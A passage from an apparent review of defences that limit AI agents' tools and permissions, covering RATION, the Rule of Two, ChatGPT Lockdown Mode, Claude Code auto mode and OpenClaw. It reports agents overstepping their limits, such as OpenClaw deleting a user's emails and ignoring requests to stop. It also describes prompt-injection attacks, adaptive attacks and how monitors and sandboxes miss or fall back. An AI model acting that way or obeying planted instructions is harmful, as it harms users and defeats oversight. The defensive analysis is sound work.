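RACG's guarantee depends on untrusted content never being able to supply an authorisation. A confirmation from the user can establish that a recipient is correct, but the body of an email can't, because an attacker could write there that the user has approved the message. When Iyer and Babu let planted text forge the authorisation, attacks succeeded 25% of the time, the same as without the gate.

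Approval rules are easy to get wrong when writing the tool descriptions. In Iyer and Babu's own test, reading an email can supply the approval to delete it. They specify that authorisations come from verified metadata or an explicit action by the user, never from free text. But metadata can at best show who sent an email, not whether the user wants to keep it, so a real deployment would need a stricter definition of "approved".

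The software also has to reject calls to hidden tools, because a model can write the name of a tool that isn't on its list. In Parkinson and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B called tools that didn't exist in 96 of 544 scenarios, even with the standard prompt. Once RACG has revealed the send tool for a legitimate reply, it doesn't check what the agent puts in the message.

### Permissions that change during a task

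RACG needs a detailed description of every tool and a goal that software can recognise. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Fujitsu that needs less preparation. The system divides tools into low-risk ones that only read and high-risk ones that change something. While the agent proposes only low-risk calls, all the low-risk tools stay available. If the agent proposes a mixture, the system withholds the high-risk tools until a later step. If the agent proposes only high-risk calls, only the tools it proposed stay available, and a second model decides whether each call fits the task.

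That last case is closer to a guardrail than to hiding a tool, because the agent has already chosen the call. The second model sees only a short summary of progress, not the agent's reasoning. But another model writes that summary partly from what the tools returned, so planted text might still influence the decision.

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), a project at Perplexity and Purdue University, also limits what an agent does over a whole task. In the researchers' example, planted text makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. Each restart is permitted, but together they keep the service offline.

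Before a task starts, a model extracts limits from the user's request, such as a named recipient or a maximum payment. It also matches the request to a category of past tasks. The category supplies a list of permitted tools, along with normal ranges for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something, and the tokens used. Ordinary software then checks every call and blocks any that breaks one of the user's limits or uses an unlisted tool.

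The software is more lenient about unusual amounts of activity. By default, it sets each threshold at the 95th percentile of past runs. If that is eight calls, the software holds the ninth and prompts the agent to reconsider. It then raises the threshold by half each time, so the next interruptions come after 12 and 18 calls. This gives a diverted agent several chances to return to its task, but it doesn't stop one that persists.

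The table gives results without and with each system. The completion figures are for runs without attacks:

| System and test | Model | Attacks that succeed | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenTRIM, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 24.3% → 2.3% | 71.1% → 77.1% |
| RATION, AgentDojo | GPT-4.1 | 62.5% → 0.0% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| RATION, AgentDyn | GPT-4.1 | 53.7% → 1.4% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| RATION, ASB | GPT-4.1 | 46.8% → 0.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |
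| RATION, DTap | GPT-5.4 | 38.7% → 16.5% | 80.7% → 80.4% |

The two AgentDojo rows use different models, so they don't show which system is better. AgenTRIM's higher completion rate probably isn't due to having fewer tools. Repeating the user's request to the agent raised completion to 78.5% in the same experiment, and AgenTRIM's progress summaries may help in a similar way. The summaries also make the system take about 1.85 times as long to run and cost twice as much.

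Most of the attacks that still succeeded against AgenTRIM were instructions to visit a particular website. Visiting a page counts as reading, so the tool for it was always available, and the attack worked about half the time. A company could label web access as high-risk, but agents finished substantially fewer tasks when every tool was treated that way.

In RATION, the user's own limits produced the largest reduction in successful attacks, from 53.7% to 9.1% on AgentDyn. Adding the list of permitted tools lowered the rate to 5.9%, and adding activity thresholds lowered it to 1.4%. The thresholds also reduced the share of tasks finished under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%, so they are worth adding only where the remaining attacks could do serious damage.

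### Where a narrow set of tools is enough

Narrow tool sets have the fewest drawbacks when the same few jobs come up every day. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) includes customer queries among the work that organisations already give to agents. RATION sorts its customer service tasks into enquiries, refunds and cancellations, changes to orders, and subscriptions, with a broader category for combined requests. An agent that tells customers where their parcels are has to look up orders and write replies, but it does not need the refund tool.

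Of the 35 developers interviewed for *The Perils of Agency* (2026), eight limited which tools their agents could access or how the agents could use them. One had replaced an adaptable agent with a predefined workflow.

Suppose a shop's agent handles 1,000 conversations a day, 40 of them with customers who want a refund. Without a refund tool, the agent must hand those customers to an employee. At £3 per handover, that costs £120 a day, so withholding the tool saves money only if mistaken and fraudulent refunds would cost more. The shop could instead let the agent refund up to £30. If that covers 30 of the 40 requests, handovers cost £30 a day, and no single mistake can cost more than £30. The shop would also need a limit on the daily total, because an attacker could ask for many small refunds.

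Open-ended work is much harder with a narrow set of tools. Du and colleagues also tested a simple filter that gives the agent only the tools that seem relevant to the user's request. Task completion fell from 68.3% to zero on AgentDyn, where agents discover what they need along the way, and from 80.7% to 29.0% on DTap, a broader test covering 14 areas of work. A request to buy something online, for instance, may not mention the email account that receives the login code, so the filter may leave out the email tool.

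A narrow set of tools also doesn't prevent misuse of the tools that remain. In another of Du and colleagues' tests, the user asked for a web page that didn't exist. Undefended agents responded unsafely in 83.3% of runs, for example by trying addresses nobody had asked them to visit. The filter reduced this only to 75.0%, because the agent needed the web tool for its task. RATION prevented unsafe responses in every run.

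Language models are not very good at choosing the smallest set of permissions either. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) found that proprietary models chose the minimum permissions 70–83% of the time, and open-source models only 20–34%. MiniScope instead calculates the minimum from the permission groups that services such as Gmail already define. The researchers used it to show that six real connectors between assistants and online services had more permissions than necessary. Users still have to approve new permissions. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user.

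### How far to trust the tests

Results from these tests can change a lot when someone else runs them. Yang and colleagues measured a violation rate of 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, while Parkinson and colleagues measured 12.9% on the same scenarios. The two groups' rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 were much closer. With the simple tool filter, agents finished 62.8% of AgentDojo's tasks in Betser and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o, but only 34.5% in Du and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4.1. A developer can't assume that a published drop in task completion will apply to a different model.

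The evidence for RACG is the narrowest, because Iyer and Babu wrote its safety tasks, risk labels and attacks themselves and haven't tried it on an independent security test. Its zero attack rate follows from the design as long as the authorisations are sound. It is less certain how often RACG would hide a tool that someone needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends measuring these false denials, along with delays and the burden on users, but finds no agreed way to evaluate these systems.

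RATION has been tested the most widely, though its weakest result came from the broadest test. It learned what normal activity looks like from other tasks in the same benchmark, which probably resemble each other more than a real user's requests do. Du and colleagues let attackers adapt to RATION in DTap's telecoms tasks. The attack success rate rose from 6.4% with fixed attacks to 15.7% with the strongest adaptive method. The attackers raised it mainly by tampering with the tool descriptions, which RATION had assumed were trustworthy. Restoring the original descriptions before each run reduced the rate to 1.2%.

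## ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

RACG and RATION choose an agent's tools for each task, so someone has to describe the tools or collect records of past tasks beforehand. This is hard for a general assistant like ChatGPT, because people ask it for almost anything. Its developers can instead find abilities that are dangerous together and remove one of them for every task. OpenAI does this with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting meant to stop attackers from stealing data.

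Much of the reasoning comes from Simon Willison, the software developer who gave prompt injection its name. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. In one of his examples, a stranger emails someone's assistant and asks it to forward that person's password reset messages and then delete them. The theft needs all three abilities because the assistant has to read the stranger's email, find the reset messages in the inbox and send them out.

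Removing one ability prevents the theft even if the model is completely fooled. A filter can miss attacks, and Willison considers even one that catches 95% of them a failure. There is good evidence for his view. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes how Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but attackers who could adapt over many attempts beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

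### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a rule for developers. Until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the model, such as deleting a file or making a payment. Willison welcomed the addition of this property because his trifecta covers only data theft. If a task needs all three properties, Meta wants a person or some other reliable check to supervise the agent. A new session starts with an empty context, so it doesn't contain text planted in the previous one.

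Meta borrowed the form of the rule from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates the Chromium guideline to 2019. Under it, code should combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Almost everything a browser handles comes from strangers, so in practice its programmers have to give up one of the other two. An email assistant also handles messages from strangers, so its developers face much the same constraint.

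Meta gives the example of Email-Bot, a hypothetical assistant that summarises new mail, keeps track of the existing inbox and sends replies. A spam email contains instructions to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. Developers could prevent this with any of the three permitted pairs, but some pairs would restrict the bot much more than others.

With B and C, Email-Bot processes mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. It can still search the inbox and send replies by itself. But it can't help with messages from new customers or recruiters, which may be the mail its owner most wants sorted. The protection fails if an attacker takes over a friend's account.

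With A and C, Email-Bot can read mail from anyone and send messages freely, but the attack is harmless because the bot has no access to sensitive data or systems. Meta suggests running it in a test environment used for training. Email-Bot is then of little use as an email assistant because it can't work with its owner's real inbox.

Combining A and B gives up the least. Email-Bot can read everything, but it can send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Its owner loses automatic replies to strangers and has to spend time reviewing drafts. This setup is close to the draft-only assistant, which wasn't worth its cost to a small firm when leaks were rare and cost little. Meta acknowledges that a user may also confirm a warning without reading it.

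For other jobs, a different pair limits the agent less. An agent that researches a public topic on the web doesn't need its user's private data, so Meta would give it A and C and run its browser without any logged-in accounts. An agent can also change pairs partway through a job. For example, it might research on the open web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. The switch has to be one-way, because restoring communication would put planted text, private data and a way to send that data out in the same session.

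### Is untrusted input plus action safe?

Meta's original diagram labelled every pair "safe". Willison objected that an agent with A and C can do harm without access to private data. For example, if an agent reads web pages and posts comments for a company, text planted on a page could make it publish abuse under the company's name. He wrote that adding an exception for this pair would spoil the simplicity of the rule.

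Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers access to any sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without B is therefore limited to changes that matter little to its user's security, such as those made in a sandbox. On this reading, the company's account is a sensitive system, so the commenting agent already has all three properties. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

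Ayzenberg's reply resolves the problem with the rule but makes the rule harder to apply. Developers can usually tell whether an agent reads strangers' text, but now they also have to predict which systems an attacker could use to cause serious harm. The rule also doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. An agent with B and C could delete a production database without any attacker, and Meta also recommends least privilege for such risks.

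### What Lockdown Mode turns off

OpenAI released Lockdown Mode on 13 February 2026 for organisations using the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI began extending the mode to personal accounts and self-serve Business accounts on 4 June, according to its *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). In Meta's terms, the mode restricts C and leaves A and B mostly unchanged.

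Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, argues that outbound communication is by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making an assistant much less useful. He also approves of OpenAI's use of ordinary software to block the connection, which leaves no second AI model for an attacker to fool.

It takes more than removing a "send" button, because ChatGPT could also leak a secret in the address of a page it loads. The table lists the main restrictions and explains how each feature could leak data:

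| Feature | In Lockdown Mode | How it could carry data out |
|---|---|---|
| Live browsing | Only stored copies of pages | A requested address can contain private text |
| Web images in replies | ChatGPT may not fetch or show them | Loading an image also requests an address |
| Deep research, which compiles reports from many sources | Off | It opens many pages without asking the user |
| Agent mode, which operates websites | Off | It could type private text into a form |
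| Code written in Canvas, an editing window | Users cannot give it network access | The code could upload data |
| File downloads for analysis | Off, but users can upload files | Fetching a file also contacts an outside server |
| App write actions on personal accounts | Blocked if they conflict with the protections | An attacker might be able to read the new message or document |

With live browsing off, ChatGPT reads pages from a cache, so its requests never leave OpenAI's network. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, warns that search results may be out of date or missing. A user can still ask about a railway's history but shouldn't rely on ChatGPT for this afternoon's train times. The mode also removes personal finance features and shopping agents but leaves memory, file uploads and image generation available.

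When Lockdown Mode reached personal accounts in June, users kept access to some of their connected data because connectors that used synced data still worked, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks*. OpenAI already holds a copy of that data, so ChatGPT can search it without contacting the outside service.

### What can still go wrong

Lockdown Mode doesn't stop text planted in a cached page or an uploaded file from reaching the model, where it can still change ChatGPT's answer. Suppose a buyer uploads quotes from three suppliers, one of which has hidden an instruction to rank its own quote first. Lockdown Mode would keep the other quotes from reaching that supplier, but the buyer might still choose the wrong quote because of ChatGPT's answer.

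Data could also leave through apps, especially in workspaces that an organisation manages. Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically turn off every app there, because some essential work depends on them. Administrators decide which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises them not to enable untrusted apps, and to avoid write actions unless they can confirm that an attacker couldn't see the result. This advice might allow adding a note to a private team document, but it would rule out posting to a public forum.

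Administrators have to judge a whole type of action before knowing what anyone will use it for, which is difficult. Information-flow control could instead check who is allowed to read each piece of data when the agent tries to share it.

The mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, which has its own network settings. A programmer who turns on Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT still has to restrict Codex separately. The mode's effect on ChatGPT Work, a newer product, is less clear. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Work in July 2026, but the help page doesn't mention it. Willison describes the product as confusing and very powerful in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*.

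Lockdown Mode has had at least one published failure. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point found a weakness in another app feature that let data leave despite the mode. OpenAI fixed the weakness on 18 September 2026 with an ordinary software fix, but no one can yet fix prompt injection itself that way.

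OpenAI has not published figures on how many people use Lockdown Mode, how many attacks it has prevented or how much work its users lose, so the case for the mode depends on its design rather than on measured results. Prevented attacks would be hard to count even if the software recorded every request it blocked, because most of those requests would probably come from ordinary browsing.

### A setting for a minority

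OpenAI originally said that the mode was suitable for "a small set of highly security-conscious users", such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most people didn't need it. It is now available on free accounts, but OpenAI still says that it isn't intended for everyone. People who don't use it get the full set of features, some with an "Elevated Risk" label.

Willison points out that the mode's existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data. OpenAI doesn't really dispute this, since it calls prompt injection a challenging research problem and says some network features carry risks the industry hasn't fully addressed. It argues that users should be able to decide whether to accept those risks.

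Leaving Lockdown Mode off by default is reasonable for someone planning a holiday, who would lose live prices and gain very little from it. It works less well for people who don't know the setting exists. Someone who uploads medical letters once a year has no particular reason to look under "Advanced security" in the settings. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would require the restrictions to apply until the user lifted them, but then most users would lose agent mode and deep research to prevent an unlikely theft.

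Leaving Lockdown Mode off can also put people other than the user at risk. A therapist who leaves it off keeps the extra features, but a leak would expose the patients. For this kind of work, the employer should make the decision, and OpenAI's managed workspaces allow that. An administrator can assign staff a role with Lockdown Mode turned on, and its restrictions apply even if another role grants the blocked feature. To restore access, a workspace owner has to remove the person from the locked-down role.

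People with personal accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat. This fits the Rule of Two well, because the rule applies to each session separately. A user could keep confidential files in a locked chat, which has A and B, and research public information in an unlocked one, which has A and C.

Lockdown Mode doesn't change ChatGPT's memory, which is the weak point of using separate chats to protect private data. If ChatGPT remembers details from earlier conversations, an unlocked chat may contain private data even if the user has uploaded nothing. Willison reports that a researcher used a similar method to get a user's name, home city and employer out of Claude's memory before Anthropic fixed the flaw. Anyone who relies on separate chats should check what ChatGPT remembers or turn memory off.

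### Who should turn it on

The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* concludes that the trade is worth making for anyone who handles sensitive data. That is too broad, because it ignores how much of the person's work depends on the missing features. If the mode prevents nine leaks in ten, it pays under the decision rule when the yearly probability of a leak without it is greater than

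p = C / (0.9 × s)

where C is the yearly value of the lost work and s is the cost of a leak. The figures below are invented:

| User | Work lost per year | Cost of a leak | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer who reviews uploaded contracts | £500 | £500,000 | 1 in 900 |
| Journalist who researches online all day | £5,000 | £500,000 | 1 in 90 |
| Household planning meals and holidays | £150 | £500 | 1 in 3 |

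Nobody has published the figures these people would need to calculate their risk, but two of the three cases are fairly easy to judge. The lawyer reads documents written by the other side, who may have a strong reason to want the client's secrets. A risk above 1 in 900 seems plausible, and the lawyer hardly needs the web to review a contract. The household would need to expect a leak about every three years, and that rate is very unlikely if nobody is targeting it.

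The journalist's data is just as sensitive as the lawyer's, but the mode costs the journalist ten times as much. Using locked chats only for confidential material might reduce the lost work to £1,000 a year. The break-even probability would fall to 1 in 450, provided nothing secret reached the unlocked chats. One careless upload would undo the benefit, so a journalist with a source in real danger should probably leave the mode on for every chat and accept the full cost.

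## Claude Code and OpenClaw, where users choose the limits

OpenAI chose what Lockdown Mode turns off, so most people only have to decide whether to use it. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, and OpenClaw, a free personal assistant, let users choose much more of what to limit. Both can run commands on the user's computer, so without limits they can do almost anything the user could do from the keyboard.

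### Four ways to run Claude Code

When a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug, the agent reads the project's files, edits some of them and runs commands to test the result. The programmer can have it ask before each action, confine its commands to a sandbox, turn off the checks, or use auto mode, in which a second AI model approves or blocks the actions.

Under Claude Code's original default, the programmer has to approve each change to a file and almost every command. Anthropic admits in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that this stops people from starting a large task and walking away.

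A sandbox restricts what a command can reach while it runs. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can change files only in the project folder and contact only approved servers, so Claude Code can run them without asking the user. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that this reduced prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. But the sandbox takes some work to set up, especially on Linux, and Anthropic warns that Docker, a widely used tool for packaging software, doesn't work inside the sandbox.

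The programmer can turn off the checks by starting Claude Code with an option called "dangerously skip permissions". The agent then works almost without interruption. It still obeys any "deny" rules the programmer has written, and by default it asks before running a few drastic commands, such as deleting the home folder. Anthropic recommends this mode only in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, because the mode offers no protection against prompt injection or the agent's own mistakes.

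Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026. In August, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, and has since done the same for the other plans. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start with manual approval. Auto mode interrupts people much less, but each check adds a short delay, and the second model sometimes blocks a harmless action or allows a dangerous one.

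### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve everything soon stop reading what they approve. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, because if 97% of the commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them too. Anthropic points out that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them before starting work, so they do read some requests. But people may reject a plan because they want a different approach, not because it is dangerous.

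Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial agents show only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command to run a Python setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. Of the 290 reports of damaged files in that study, 31 involved prompts that didn't tell the user enough, and 80 involved actions that the user had let the agent take without asking.

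Claude Code's users often did the same. In Anthropic's August data, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. About 62% of users had used that mode at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Nearly half of command-line users had written rules that let some commands run automatically. Many of these rules covered every Python or Node program, which amounts to allowing almost anything.

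Given these habits, auto mode should be compared with what people would otherwise do, and many Claude Code users were approving actions with a quick click or not checking them at all. A fair comparison using TCR@k, which scores agents at a fixed number of approvals, depends on the same thing.

### How auto mode judges an action

Most actions do not go to the second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit the project without review, because the programmer can inspect and undo those edits later. The classifier reviews riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests.

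The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the text its tools return. The agent therefore can't talk the classifier into approving an action, and instructions planted on a web page can't reach the classifier directly. This also removes some useful information. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job on a shared computer, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

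The review has two stages. A fast first stage blocks anything that looks suspicious, and a slower second stage reconsiders only what the first one blocked. Anthropic tested the launch version on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data:

| Stages used | Ordinary actions blocked | Real excesses missed | Artificial thefts missed |
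|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Adding the second stage reduces wrong blocks from 85 to 4 in every 1,000 ordinary actions, but it lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. The 17% is based on only 52 real cases, which are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a pull request (a set of code changes submitted for review) hasn't given it permission to overwrite the project's shared history, even though that is one way to tidy up.

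When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This makes wrong blocks less annoying and limits how many times a hijacked agent can try. At the launch version's 5.7% miss rate, there would be about a 16% chance that at least one of three independent attempts to steal data gets past the classifier.

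Anthropic described auto mode as better for people who had turned off the checks, but arguably worse for anyone who read every prompt carefully.

### Testing people against the classifier

By August, Anthropic had evidence that few people read that carefully. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

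The reported totals also show how often the testers and the classifier made the same mistake:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If a command had run only when both the classifier and the tester approved it, the number stopped would have risen only from 937 to 943, so a distracted person adds little protection beyond the classifier. The testers also got worse during a session. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

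The experiment probably exaggerates the difference between people and the classifier. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and an engineer working on a company's live database might read more carefully. The test was also fairly easy for the classifier. In March, its hardest task had been judging whether the user had agreed to a command, but in this test nobody had asked for the dangerous command, so there was little doubt. Still, people would have to stop more than six times as many dangerous commands to match the classifier, and owning the code seems unlikely to make that much difference.

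Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have preferred manual approval for their riskiest work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the sessions.

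Anthropic's productivity claim has a similar problem. Among its business customers, people who used auto mode submitted about 25% more pull requests. But they may already have been the busiest programmers, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful software.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, because an agent that runs for hours without supervision is a more attractive product. Outside groups have also tested auto mode, some at Anthropic's request and others in academic research such as *Ajar* (2026).

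### When a person should still approve

Approving commands can cost more than it saves. Suppose an agent proposes 100 reviewable actions a day, one in 5,000 is dangerous, and each dangerous one costs £1,000 to put right. The programmer's time costs £60 an hour. In the table, the rates for quick approval and auto mode come from Anthropic's experiment, and the other figures are invented:

| Arrangement | Dangerous actions stopped | Daily cost of time | Expected daily harm | Total |
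|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | £0 | £20 | £20 |
| Quick approval, 10 seconds each | 13.6% | £17 | £17 | £34 |
| Careful approval, 1 minute each | 95% | £100 | £1 | £101 |
| Auto mode | 89% | About £0 | £2 | £2 |

With these figures, quick approval is worse than no checks, because it takes £17 of the programmer's time each day to prevent less than £3 of harm. Careful approval stops a few more dangerous actions than auto mode, but the extra £100 a day is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than about £83,000.

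The programmer could instead use auto mode for most actions and write a rule that makes Claude Code ask before any command that affects the live system. If there are two such commands a day, reading them carefully costs £2. This is worthwhile if a mistake would cost more than about £1,700 and those two commands include every dangerous action. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) similarly found, in a simulation of tired users, that fewer prompts help only if the important ones remain. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

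### Why a sandbox is different

Manual approval and auto mode are probabilistic safeguards because a person or a classifier has to judge an action before it happens, and either can be wrong. A properly configured sandbox is deterministic, since its limits don't depend on that judgement. If someone approves a harmless-looking setup script that tries to change system files, the operating system blocks the change and applies the same restriction to every program the script starts.

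The guarantee covers only what the sandbox blocks. The agent can still delete the whole project, which is inside the sandbox, and by default it can read most of the computer's files. If the programmer has approved access to GitHub, a site for sharing code, a hijacked agent could upload private files to an attacker's account there. Auto mode might catch the deletion or the upload by comparing it with the user's request, so it makes sense to use both auto mode and the sandbox.

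Anthropic's guide explains that if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it unless the user has changed a setting. The agent can also propose retrying a failed command outside the sandbox. This normally requires the user's approval, but if the user has turned off approval checks, the command runs without it. Anyone relying on the sandbox as a firm limit would need to turn off these retries.

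Users also write limits in ordinary language, often in CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that the agent reads. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, examined 481 of these files and found 870 security rules. Built-in controls could enforce only about 4–16% of the rules without extra code, depending on how strictly Yan defined a match. For example, a deny rule can enforce an instruction not to publish a package by blocking the command, but no built-in control can fully enforce an instruction to keep secrets out of logs, because none can recognise every secret. Both instructions look the same in the file, so the programmer cannot tell from it which one Claude Code can enforce.

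An instruction given in conversation is even less secure, because the agent may lose it. When a long session fills the model's context, the software compresses earlier messages to make room. Anthropic warns in its documentation that this can remove an instruction such as "don't push", and auto mode then stops enforcing it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a hard guarantee.

### Why people gave OpenClaw so much access

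OpenClaw's most famous accident happened after compaction removed an instruction of this kind. The software developer Peter Steinberger released the agent in November 2025. It runs on the user's computer and uses a language model to manage email and calendars, browse the web, run programs and send messages through apps such as WhatsApp. Krebs on Security (2026) says it is most useful when it has complete access to the user's digital life.

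That access was a large part of its appeal. Other assistants could do many of the same jobs, but OpenClaw acts without waiting for a prompt. Users described building websites from their phones while putting a baby to sleep, and having agents fix software while they were away from their desks.

*OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Ben Seri of the company Zafran Security as saying of OpenClaw that "the only rule is that it has no rules". Users could customise it almost however they liked. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Goldman that more access makes such systems more interesting and more dangerous. He also thought most users were unlikely to fully understand the security problems. That is a serious objection to letting users choose the limits, because they can't weigh risks they don't know about.

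### How OpenClaw deleted a researcher's email

Summer Yue is the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, so lack of expertise doesn't explain what happened when she used OpenClaw. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. She then connected it to her main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, with the instruction "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026).

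The main inbox was much larger, and the job triggered compaction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that OpenClaw lost Yue's instruction in the process and began deleting email. She messaged it from her phone to stop, but it carried on. It had deleted more than 200 emails by the time she ran to the Mac mini where it was running and ended the processes.

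Yue posted about the incident on 23 February 2026 and called it a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*. She had taken reasonable precautions by testing the agent first and telling it to wait. But the test inbox was too small to reveal the problem, and the instruction was only text in the model's context, so nothing outside the model enforced it.

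### Which limit would have saved the emails

Read-only access to Yue's mail would have prevented the accident, because OpenClaw couldn't have deleted any messages even after forgetting her instruction. She had asked only for suggestions, and the agent could still have made those.

Carrying out the suggestions by hand would have taken her extra time, ten minutes to delete 200 emails at three seconds each. To save that time, ordinary software could have moved exactly the messages on her approved list to a recoverable folder. She would then have had only one list to check, whereas 200 separate prompts would have encouraged the same careless clicking that Anthropic found.

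Removing only the function for deleting mail in bulk would have helped less, because an agent can delete messages one at a time in a loop. A cap enforced by the mail software would work better. If it required confirmation after every ten deletions, Yue would have lost at most ten emails before the agent had to stop. A cap is useful when an agent needs to delete things, but someone has to choose a number that doesn't constantly interrupt legitimate work.

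A working stop button would also have reduced the damage but not prevented it. If the agent deleted one email a second and Yue noticed after 20 seconds, she would still have lost 20 emails. The button has to end the process directly, because a "stop" message goes to the same model that is making the mistake and works only if the model reads and follows it. Stopping an email agent is simpler than stopping a two-legged robot, which could fall on someone.

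A sandbox around the Mac mini probably wouldn't have helped, because OpenClaw had permission to use the email account and could delete the emails without breaking into anything.

### Companies that banned OpenClaw

Some companies had already decided they couldn't make OpenClaw safe enough. OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026), an incident record from early February, lists Naver, Kakao and Danggeun among those that banned it. Meta also banned it, according to OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans*.

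The risk of attack was another reason to limit OpenClaw, besides the agent's own mistakes. The security tester Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages exposed to the internet. An outsider could use a misconfigured page to read private messages and copy the agent's passwords and keys. Strangers could also publish add-ons for OpenClaw, and O'Reilly demonstrated how easily someone could use one for an attack.

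Some people never chose to run OpenClaw. Krebs on Security describes an attack on Cline, another coding assistant, that began in January 2026. Cline's developers used an AI agent to sort problem reports from the public, and an attacker put instructions for the agent in the title of a report. The attacker then exploited several other weaknesses to get an unauthorised change into an official Cline update. The update installed OpenClaw, with full access to the system, on thousands of computers.

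A company that bans OpenClaw can't use it even for low-risk jobs such as summarising public documents, but it doesn't have to check how each employee has configured it. That seems a fair trade-off for a business holding customers' data, since one badly configured copy could expose all of it. A ban makes less sense for a hobbyist running OpenClaw on a spare computer with no private accounts connected.

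### Giving OpenClaw fewer tools

A company could also keep OpenClaw and restrict its tools. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) found that OpenClaw gave every session at least 15 tools, although summarising a document typically used only one. An agent asked for a summary could therefore also run shell commands and start other agents. The paper's system, AgentWarden, published in April 2026, uses a small model to sort each session into one of six types based on the user's first message. It then shows OpenClaw only the tools for that type and blocks the rest in OpenClaw's settings. If the model can't identify the type, the session gets only tools for reading and searching.

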